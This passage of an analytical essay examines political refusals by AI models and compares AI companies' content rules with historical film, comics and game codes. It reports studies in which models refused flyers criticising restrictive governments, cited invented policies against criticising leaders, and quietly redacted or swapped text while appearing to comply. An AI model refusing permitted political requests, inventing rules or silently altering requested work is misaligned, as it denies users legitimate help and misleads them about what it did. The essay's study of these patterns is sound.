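The 22 percent does not measure political bias, however, because "no" was not consistently the left-wing or the right-wing answer. Some questions also had only one sensible answer. One was whether event organisers should always prioritise people's safety, and DeepSeek's failure to argue against this is not evidence of its politics.

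The instructions may also have confused the models. They had to find the arguments for a "no" and turn them into a confident post that neither repeated nor directly answered the question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek nearly always argued "no" when they only had to answer the question directly, and a company that wanted to suppress a position would presumably suppress it in direct answers too. Confusion does not explain everything, since Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions well and the reversals clustered on certain topics. But many topics had only five questions, so the topic figures are rough.

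GPT-4o also classified the posts, and it agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. Its errors can't have been spread evenly across the posts, because it classified only 2 percent of Gemini's "yes" posts as being on the wrong side. The errors could still have affected the results for posts whose position was unclear.

### Criticising governments at home and abroad

The largest independent test of one-sided refusals is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about social media posts. In March 2026 the board asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, for protest flyers and satirical poems about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan,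 Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or do not enforce them.

On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive group and 14 percent of those about the permissive group. Refusal rates varied widely between models, eight of which are shown below.

| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
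| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 point |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were following a subject rule. It refused almost a quarter of the requests but treated the two groups of governments alike. Gemini 3 Pro refused far fewer, but nearly all its refusals protected governments that punish their critics.

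The board sent its requests in English from an address in Australia, to models running mostly on American servers, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the user. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Other models responded that they had a policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Trump and King Charles.

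The board's classification software agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time. The board counted a "satirical" poem containing no criticism as a refusal, so its figures include some stance redirection. The study's main weakness is its sample of countries. It collected thousands of responses for each side of the comparison, but each side includes only five places, which differ in much more than their speech laws. Taiwan, which protects speech well, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The Claude models refused most often there. Taiwan's dispute with China might explain that, but its own laws cannot.

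The board also compared criticism of one government with criticism of another, but not with praise of the same government, which would best identify viewpoint control. If Claude Sonnet 4 would also refuse to write a poem praising the Saudi crown prince, it is avoiding Saudi politics in general, but if it would write one, it is favouring the prince.

When the board asked the models for opinions, they did not seem to favour restrictive governments. They were less likely to say people should support these governments than permissive ones. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against them, but usually because protesting there is dangerous. That danger does not justify refusing to write a poem for someone in Australia, though it is a reasonable concern for someone in Riyadh.

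### The companies' tests of political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their own models in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair presented the same task from opposing political sides. A model lost marks if it wrote a polished essay for one side and a cursory summary for the other, so the test could detect unequal help as well as refusals. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent.

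Anthropic used a Claude model as the grader, which could have favoured its own products, though two competitors still scored higher. The test mostly covered American politics, and a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike while being too cautious about Saudi Arabia. The results therefore don't contradict the Oversight Board's finding that an older Claude model protected foreign governments.

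OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side, expressing a political opinion as its own, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias than its earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal questions led to more bias than conservative ones did.

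It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any political bias. That share is low partly because most people use ChatGPT for things like homework, recipes and emails. If only one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

### Have the restrictions loosened?

Subject rules have loosened in some areas and tightened in others. OpenAI's published rules now give adults more freedom on controversial subjects and, on paper, on sex, but have become stricter for teenagers and people in distress. Models probably refuse fewer political requests than in early 2024, since the same think tank found them more open a year later. The size of the change is unknown because later studies set different tasks. For example, GPT-5 repeated nearly every Wikipedia page, while GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent of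 requests for flyers and poems about free countries, but this difference doesn't mean that OpenAI became stricter between the two models.

No comparable record exists for viewpoint control. To measure a trend, researchers would have to send the same opposing requests to each generation of models since 2022, and none of these studies did so. The existing evidence suggests that leading models other than Llama 4 now treat the two main American parties fairly evenly, and that several leading models shielded repressive governments from criticism in early 2026. The second finding is more worrying because it comes from an outside body and because the people affected have the fewest other ways to speak.

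Stance redirection is the least studied. The best figures cover two models from mid-2025, and OpenAI has since removed one of them, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. The problem could become more common as companies replace refusals with partial help. Dai and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly appeared to comply while redacting or replacing some of the text, and they left such cases out of their refusal rates. Users may not notice when an essay differs slightly from what they requested, although they would know from a refusal that something was missing.

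### Why a pattern does not reveal an intention

All of these studies examined what models wrote, which cannot show what their makers wanted. A model's own explanation for a refusal is little help, as the invented policies on world leaders show. The explanation is also text that training has made likely, and it may be unrelated to what caused the refusal.

Training data alone could produce much of the pattern that the Oversight Board found. Suppose a company's rules never mention Saudi Arabia, but the company trains its model to avoid helping people do dangerous things. The training data includes thousands of articles about Saudi critics going to prison and very few about British critics going to prison. The model therefore associates a Saudi protest flyer with danger and refuses to write it. A neutral safety rule then shields the crown prince from criticism because his government imprisons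 its critics.

Censorship can also enter the data more directly. If a government removes criticism from its country's websites, a model trained on those sites will learn from more praise than criticism. Human graders can add to the effect by rewarding cautious answers about countries they know little about.

In Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Greene and Shapiro argue that differences between the big commercial models must come from the companies' design choices rather than their training data, because the models probably learn from similar text. This is a fair argument, but design choices can have unintended effects. For example, Google deliberately tuned its image generator to show a range of people, but did not intend it to draw multiracial German soldiers.

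Differences between one company's models also make a deliberate policy less likely. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the board's requests for criticism, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of those about restrictive governments. If Google had decided to protect the king of Thailand, it would probably have done so in both models. Grok also suggests that a company's intentions can't be reliably inferred from its model's answers. xAI presented it as "anti-woke", but a 2025 assessment cited in the think tank's report found that Grok 3's answers slanted strongly to the left.

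In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, a member of the board, accepts that many of the effects may come from "inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship", and argues that companies should prevent the harm either way. He is right that a dissident who is refused a flyer is no better off if the refusal was a mistake. The cause does affect the remedy, though. A company may fix a mistake once someone publishes the numbers, but it probably won't fix refusals it agreed to in a bargain with a government.

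Researchers could narrow down the cause with open-weight models, whose parameters are public. For some of these models, the company also releases the version from before it trained the model to follow instructions and refuse requests. Researchers could measure how readily each version continues a flyer against the Saudi government and one against the British government. If the difference appears only in the finished model, the later training caused it. To learn whether anyone intended that result, researchers would still need the company's instructions to its graders and staff messages about them.

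## Does the history of the codes predict what AI companies will do

Researchers can measure what AI models refuse today, but no test can measure what companies will do in ten years. The older codes are useful evidence because their histories are complete. The argument from them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Commercial content codes came to control political viewpoints.
2. The causes were vague rules, reviewers with wide discretion, organised pressure, and a gatekeeper that made the rules hard to ignore.
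3. AI companies face the same causes.
4. So AI companies' restrictions will tend to control viewpoints too, unless something prevents it.

An argument that depends on three plausible premises can still be weak. Someone who is 70 percent confident in each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 34 percent confident that all three are true. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but the history of the codes would not have established it.

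In *Comic Book Alignment* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares AI alignment, the effort to make models follow human values, to the Comics Code. He had given up on the bland comics of the 1970s, but returned in college for series such as *Watchmen*, which did not carry the Code's seal. He grants that the parallel is not direct, but expects any enforced set of values to make a model's writing duller. This concern is separate from viewpoint control, since a model could treat both sides of an issue equally and still write dully about them.

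In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) places the printing press, comics, video games and ChatGPT in one cycle of wonder, fear and restriction. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. But even without new laws, industries could still adopt private codes, as they often did to avoid legislation.

### Are three famous codes a fair sample?

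The film, comics and broadcasting codes are well known partly because people fought over them. Few historians study codes that worked as intended without controversy. For example, *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) reports that early television commercials for beer and wine could not show Santa Claus or anyone drinking. It is hard to see how that code could have controlled a political viewpoint.

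Video games are a fairer test, because their rating system began much as the Comics Code did. Violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* had caused an outcry, and at a Senate hearing in December 1993 a senator warned the industry that Congress would police it if it didn't police itself. Senator Joseph Lieberman threatened to create a federal rating commission, and the publishers launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994.

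At first, a publisher paid $500 and sent the ESRB a half-hour tape of its game's most graphic scenes. A small team watched the tape and chose one of five ratings, from Early Childhood to Adults Only. The ESRB can fine a company up to $1 million for submitting incomplete or misleading material.

The Adults Only rating works almost like a ban because console makers and most shops refuse games that have it, even though GamesRadar points out that its minimum age is 18, compared with 17 for the Mature rating. When *The Punisher* got an Adults Only rating for violence, its developers edited the game and resubmitted it for a Mature rating, according to Game Developer. The ESRB re-rated *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* as Adults Only after players unlocked a hidden sex scene, and most major American retailers stopped selling it. GamesRadar reports that one harsh decision led another studio, Monolith,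 to remove questionable material from its own games.

Even so, there is no clear case of the ESRB using a rating against a political position. Most of the 25 released games with the Adults Only rating contain strong sexual content, and a few others got it for extreme violence or real-money gambling or rewards. A game that celebrates a war can get the same rating as one that condemns it if both are equally bloody. This evidence doesn't cover anything publishers cut before submitting a game, but the known changes to *The Punisher* concerned violence.

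Warning labels on music have stayed narrow too. In 1985 the Parents Music Resource Center, a campaign group led by the wives of prominent Washington politicians, asked record companies to rate albums, with separate marks for sex, violence, drugs and the occult. After a Senate hearing, the companies agreed only to a general warning about explicit lyrics, and each company decides which of its albums need one. According to Minow and Minow (2023), in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, the Federal Trade Commission later found that film and game companies largely complied with their own labelling systems and that music companies complied less.

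But narrow labels did not keep politics out of music disputes. In 1992 police organisations called for a boycott of Time Warner over "Cop Killer", a song by Ice-T's band Body Count, and Ice-T withdrew it from the album. As with the broadcasting blacklist, campaigners did not need a written code to put pressure on companies.

| System | What reviewers judged | Could their decision cost a work most of its audience? | Did it control political viewpoints? |
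|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code, from 1934 | What a film showed and what attitude it took | Yes | Yes |
| Comics Code, from 1954 | What a comic showed and what attitude it took | Yes | Yes, from its first version |
| Radio ban on selling time, from 1939 | Whether a subject was controversial | Sometimes, if free time was scarce | Probably, against unions |
| Film ratings, from 1968 | What a film showed | Yes, at the highest rating | No clear case |
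| Music labels, from 1985 | Whether lyrics were explicit | At some shops | No clear case |
| Game ratings, from 1994 | What a game showed | Yes, at the highest rating | No clear case |

Labelling explains only part of the difference. A label usually leaves people free to buy the work, but an Adults Only rating stops most sales and still has not been used for political ends. A better explanation is that ESRB raters judge how much sex or violence a game contains, while Joseph Breen and the Comics Code office also judged what a story implied about marriage, the police or the government.

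The labelling systems are also more recent, so changes in law or public attitudes might explain why they stayed narrow. The 1989 Comics Code is evidence against this explanation. It dates from the same period but still controlled viewpoints, since its reviewers had to consider whether a story showed the government and its agencies favourably.

The first premise is therefore too broad. The evidence supports the narrower claim that codes tend to control viewpoints when their reviewers judge the attitude a work expresses, and do so much less when reviewers only classify what the work shows.

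### Did those four causes produce viewpoint control?

Video games also cast doubt on the second premise. The ESRB faced pressure from politicians and parents, its raters used judgement, and console makers and shops acted as gatekeepers. It apparently did not control viewpoints, so those three causes cannot be enough on their own. Viewpoint control also doesn't require all four causes, since the radio ban was fairly clear and the broadcasting blacklist had no written rule.

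The premise can still be defended as a claim that vague rules and broad discretion raise the risk of reviewers controlling viewpoints. When Breen first rejected *Black Legion*, he cited a policy that the Production Code did not contain. The Comics Code office could obstruct the story about a black astronaut because a catch-all clause let it reject almost anything. After Hollywood's trade association narrowed Breen's discretion in 1939, his office became more cautious about objecting to political films. Campaigners, foreign governments and the reviewers' own opinions helped determine which viewpoints the reviewers restricted.

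A strong gatekeeper makes every rule more effective, including bad ones. Former FCC chairman Newton Minow and legal scholar Martha Minow want social media companies to adopt industry-wide rules. They list conditions that researchers associate with effective self-regulation, including five that Hollywood had in 1934: activist engagement, pressure from customers, the threat of outside enforcement, companies that own several stages of the business, and a strong trade association.

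The Production Code succeeded if we judge it by how well companies complied. Cusumano and colleagues report that, according to New York's censors, the number of films needing cuts or bans fell by 70 percent between 1934 and 1940. In the same years, Breen's office kept *Blockade* from identifying the two sides in the Spanish Civil War. If we judge a code only by compliance, we will miss this kind of control over viewpoints.

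### Do AI companies face the same causes?

AI companies' rules on contested subjects are more like the Comics Code than game ratings. Someone has to judge what a text says about its subject to decide whether it is hateful, misleading or manipulative. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) found that companies' policies were vague and expansive. In one example, from an essay in *Time* the same year, ChatGPT and Gemini both praised the comedian Lenny Bruce, whom an American court had convicted of obscenity, for challenging social norms, but neither would give examples of what he had said.

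A 2024 study collected more than 250,000 outputs from OpenAI's moderation filter to see which scripts it let ChatGPT write. Penn Engineering reports that a filter that is too strict can harm the groups it is meant to protect, because it also stops the model from writing about them. Breen's policy on racial prejudice had the same effect when he rejected *Stevedore*, a story that condemned racial violence. These AI examples are more than two years old, and companies have since written longer rules and trained some models to refuse less. But the rules still depend on judgements about meaning, and Klyman found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely explain how they enforce their policies.

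#### Competition and the lack of a common code

AI companies have no shared seal of approval, and their published rules differ widely. In April 2024 Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 restrictions Klyman counted, OpenAI's 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute's only six. A user whose request one company refuses can try another. That was much harder for a film producer in 1935, when the largest studios and their theatres had all agreed to the same code.

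But many companies build their products on a few general models, called base models. If a developer trains one of these to avoid an argument, then a homework app, an office assistant and a search tool built on that model may all avoid the argument too. Their users may not know which model they are using.

Cloud companies could also create a common code without meaning to. Amazon's cloud service offers models from several developers whose policies differ. Klyman points out that a cloud company that wanted a single policy for all of them would have to apply the strictest rule on each subject to every model. If three developers each banned 20 things, with no overlap, the combined policy would ban 60. Hollywood similarly made one version of a film to satisfy many censors.

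Companies can also coordinate deliberately. Douek (2020) warns in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that competing social media companies may jointly decide what people can say online, with no more accountability than a monopoly. No such cartel exists for AI models' political answers. The Oversight Board's study is evidence that companies might impose similar restrictions without one, because several companies' models protected the same kinds of government from criticism. But other models did not, so users could still get their poem or flyer from a competitor.

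#### Open-weight models as a way round

People can avoid a company's content rules more completely with an open-weight model. They can run a copy on their own computer, without the company's filters, and train it further to refuse less. Klyman notes that courts might not enforce the company's licence terms.

However, most people download a model from a hosting site or use a finished product. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe how Hugging Face, the largest such site, handled GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded in 2022. He had trained the model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep it up if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled some of its easy-to-use features. The staff later blocked it completely.

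Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan without a policy that covered the case. There were good reasons to block a model that produced racist abuse, but a site with that much discretion could also block a model because of its politics. People who had already downloaded GPT-4chan could still use and share it.

An open-weight model may also replace one company's restrictions with another's. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, but its model in the Wikipedia test often refused requests about subjects that are sensitive in China. Someone with enough skill can retrain such a model, but an ordinary user is likely to use it as released.

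Comics publishers could avoid the Comics Code from the start by printing magazines instead. Yet the code kept much of its power until the early 1980s, when specialist shops could support publishers that ignored it. Similarly, open-weight models already let determined users avoid AI companies' content rules. For most other people, these models will matter only if someone builds a convenient product on them and gatekeepers such as app stores accept it.

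#### Private conversations and physical dangers

Some writers reject the comparison with older media because a chatbot answers one person at a time. Caroline De Cock, a communications consultant, argues in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that a private chat resembles thinking aloud with a friend and should be restricted less than a public post. Daniel Lord worried that theatres admitted adults and children together, but this concern hardly applies to a chatbot when the company knows the user is an adult.

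Others think the similarities matter more. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) groups chatbots with search engines and social media as digital media platforms. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) finds that generative AI and social media differ mostly in degree. Social media companies usually remove a post after it has appeared, so people can see that it has gone, while a chatbot company usually restricts an answer before the user gets it, and the user may not know why it changed.

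Historians can compare Breen's letters with the scripts he read, but when a model refuses a request, nobody has a copy of the answer it would have given under different training. What a model refuses can also change overnight. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Images that Bing Image Creator won't create*, a user describes asking for a picture of a speaker addressing people with gags over their mouths, for a cartoon about social media companies suppressing speech. Bing made the picture one day and refused the same request the next. The filter may have associated gags with sexual violence, so this is weak evidence of political bias but a good example of an unannounced change.

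Investigators can, however, test an AI model for political bias by sending it two versions of the same request, one with the politics reversed, thousands of times. They can't repeat Breen's review of *Blockade* in this way. They have to run these tests while the model is still available, because a company may replace it within a year.

Unlike a film about a poisoner, an AI model might help someone make a new poison. The older media did not pose this kind of physical danger, so we can learn very little from the history of film or comics about whether AI companies' rules on biological weapons are excessive. Gorwa and Veale also stress that models are both content and tools that people can use for many purposes.

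A company can still apply a sensible rule about danger too broadly, for example to a peaceful protest flyer. The comparison with older codes applies again once a safety rule affects political arguments, so the third premise holds for companies' rules on contested subjects but not for all their rules.

### What the argument can predict

The film code's rules on sex became looser in the 1950s, while its staff remained strict about some political films. OpenAI's published rules on controversial subjects have also become looser since 2024. This seems to count against the conclusion, but the film code shows that looser rules overall do not rule out viewpoint control.

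A prediction that restrictions will tilt "unless something prevents it" is also hard to prove wrong, because its defenders can always find something that prevented it. A more useful version would predict that after an organised campaign or official threat from one side, a company's next models will favour that side more than its earlier ones did. Researchers could test this by sending the same paired requests to each new model. If several companies went through strong campaigns and the gaps in how their models treated the two sides did not change, the argument would have failed.

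The history of the codes doesn't reliably show which side would benefit. The radio code's drafters wanted to limit the power of money, but their ban probably hurt unions. Breen discouraged anti-fascist films partly to protect foreign sales, and the government attacked his policy in court. AI companies today face demands from foreign governments, American officials who think models lean left, and customers who want fewer refusals. These pressures may cancel out on some subjects and reinforce each other on others.

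The record therefore suggests that AI companies with vague rules on contested subjects and little outside scrutiny will probably hinder some viewpoints, often by accident. It does not support the stronger claim that their models will come to defend a single political line, because the companies have different rules and their users have more alternatives than film audiences did.

### Safeguards and their costs

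American law may leave most safeguards to the companies. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that courts would treat AI-generated content as protected speech and would probably strike down laws that dictate how platforms moderate content. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to businesses that build on the models. But Klyman points out that the Act does not require developers to enforce those policies or to ban any particular use.

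#### Separating enforceable rules from advice

Hollywood tried this separation after Francis Harmon's 1938 memo. It probably made political films easier to produce, but it could not correct a bad written rule, and Breen still used the Code's demand for fairness to nations to soften *Man Hunt*. The separation also did not last. By 1955 Breen's successors were again treating a political worry, this time about *Trial*, as a reason to withhold a seal.

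An AI company could train its model to refuse only when a written rule requires it, and to identify that rule. Otherwise the model would do the task and add a warning if the user needed one. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes a study that recommends warnings instead of blocks where possible. Under this policy, the model would help with some harmful requests that the rule writers did not foresee. That risk is reasonable for political essays but too high for weapons, where a company may need to refuse first and write a better rule later.

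#### Publishing rules and changes

The 1939 radio code was public, so a union could challenge its ban on selling airtime for controversial issues, and the FCC could explain what was wrong with the ban. The comics association kept its detailed guidelines confidential after 1989, which made similar criticism much harder. But even reading the film Code would not have revealed Breen's policy on racial prejudice, because he never added it to the text.

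AI companies should therefore publish results as well as rules. With each new model, they could report how it responded to a fixed set of paired requests and how its responses differed from the previous model's. However, people can use detailed rules to get round filters. A company could publish its political rules in full and share the details of its weapons filters only with trusted auditors, though the public would then have to trust those auditors.

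#### Age tiers

Film ratings let studios make films for adults without having to make them suitable for children. Of all the safeguards, ratings have the strongest historical support, because they reduced restrictions and probably viewpoint control too. A chatbot company could likewise let adults write erotica or violent fiction without offering it to children.

Console makers reject Adults Only games. If app stores and payment firms likewise reject adult chatbots, the adult tier may exist in AI companies' rules but not in practice. Film ratings have also become more lenient toward violence that sells. Cusumano and colleagues cite research finding more gun violence in PG-13 films, which children can see without an adult, than in R-rated ones. PG-13 films earned 48 percent of box-office revenue between 1995 and 2020, so studios had good reason to fit as much violence as possible into that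 rating.

Age checks can also violate privacy, since a company may need to see identity documents or closely analyze people's conversations. If the company makes the check stricter to catch more children, it will wrongly restrict more adults. Age tiers also don't loosen restrictions on political viewpoints that the company applies to users of every age.

#### Appeals

The value of a right of appeal depends on who hears the appeals. Until mid-1934 studios could appeal to a jury of producers, as MGM did successfully over *Queen Christina*. This system protected film-makers but made the Code almost unenforceable. Afterwards studios appealed to a board of companies from their own industry, which was unlikely to defend a film that threatened foreign sales. The appeal over *The Pawnbroker* succeeded in 1965, when the industry already wanted looser rules.

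Meta's Oversight Board, which began with about twenty outside members, is a more independent model. Minow and Minow think it could help social media companies regulate themselves better, while Appel notes that critics set up a rival board to demand more independence. In a survey that Minow and Minow cite, 47 percent of Americans wanted independent boards to review social media companies' decisions, 18 percent preferred the companies themselves, and 5 percent preferred the federal government.

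Individual appeals need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose a company's models refuse a million requests a day and users appeal one in a thousand. If a reviewer can decide 40 cases a day, the company needs 25 reviewers. Delay is a greater problem, because a student who needs an essay tonight will not wait a week. Appeals would do more good if, after each successful one, the company tested similar requests and corrected the model for everyone. But the company would have to store the disputed conversations, and organised campaigners might submit thousands of appeals to make their complaint look common.

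#### Outside audits

Audits can check simple rules well. In the game industry, for example, an auditor needs no political judgement to see whether a shop sold a Mature game to a fifteen-year-old. According to the ESRB, retailers in its council agree to two audits a year, in which mystery shoppers test whether shops sell restricted games to people under the minimum age.

Political balance is harder to audit, but paired requests provide a comparable test. The Oversight Board found gaps between governments, which the companies' published tests of American politics did not cover. Auditors need reliable access. Klyman cites a study in which none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers, so an investigator who sends forbidden requests may lose their account.

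Audits also cost money, and a company can train its model to do well on questions it has seen before. The auditor may be biased too. In the 1950s broadcasters relied on Aware, Inc. to judge whether performers had cleared themselves, and this supposed check became another way to control opinions. Auditors should therefore publish their question pairs after each test so that others can see whether they were fair.

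Companies should also accept audits from several groups with different politics. This would produce conflicting reports and extra expense, but if every company needed the same auditor's approval, that auditor's opinions could become the industry's code.
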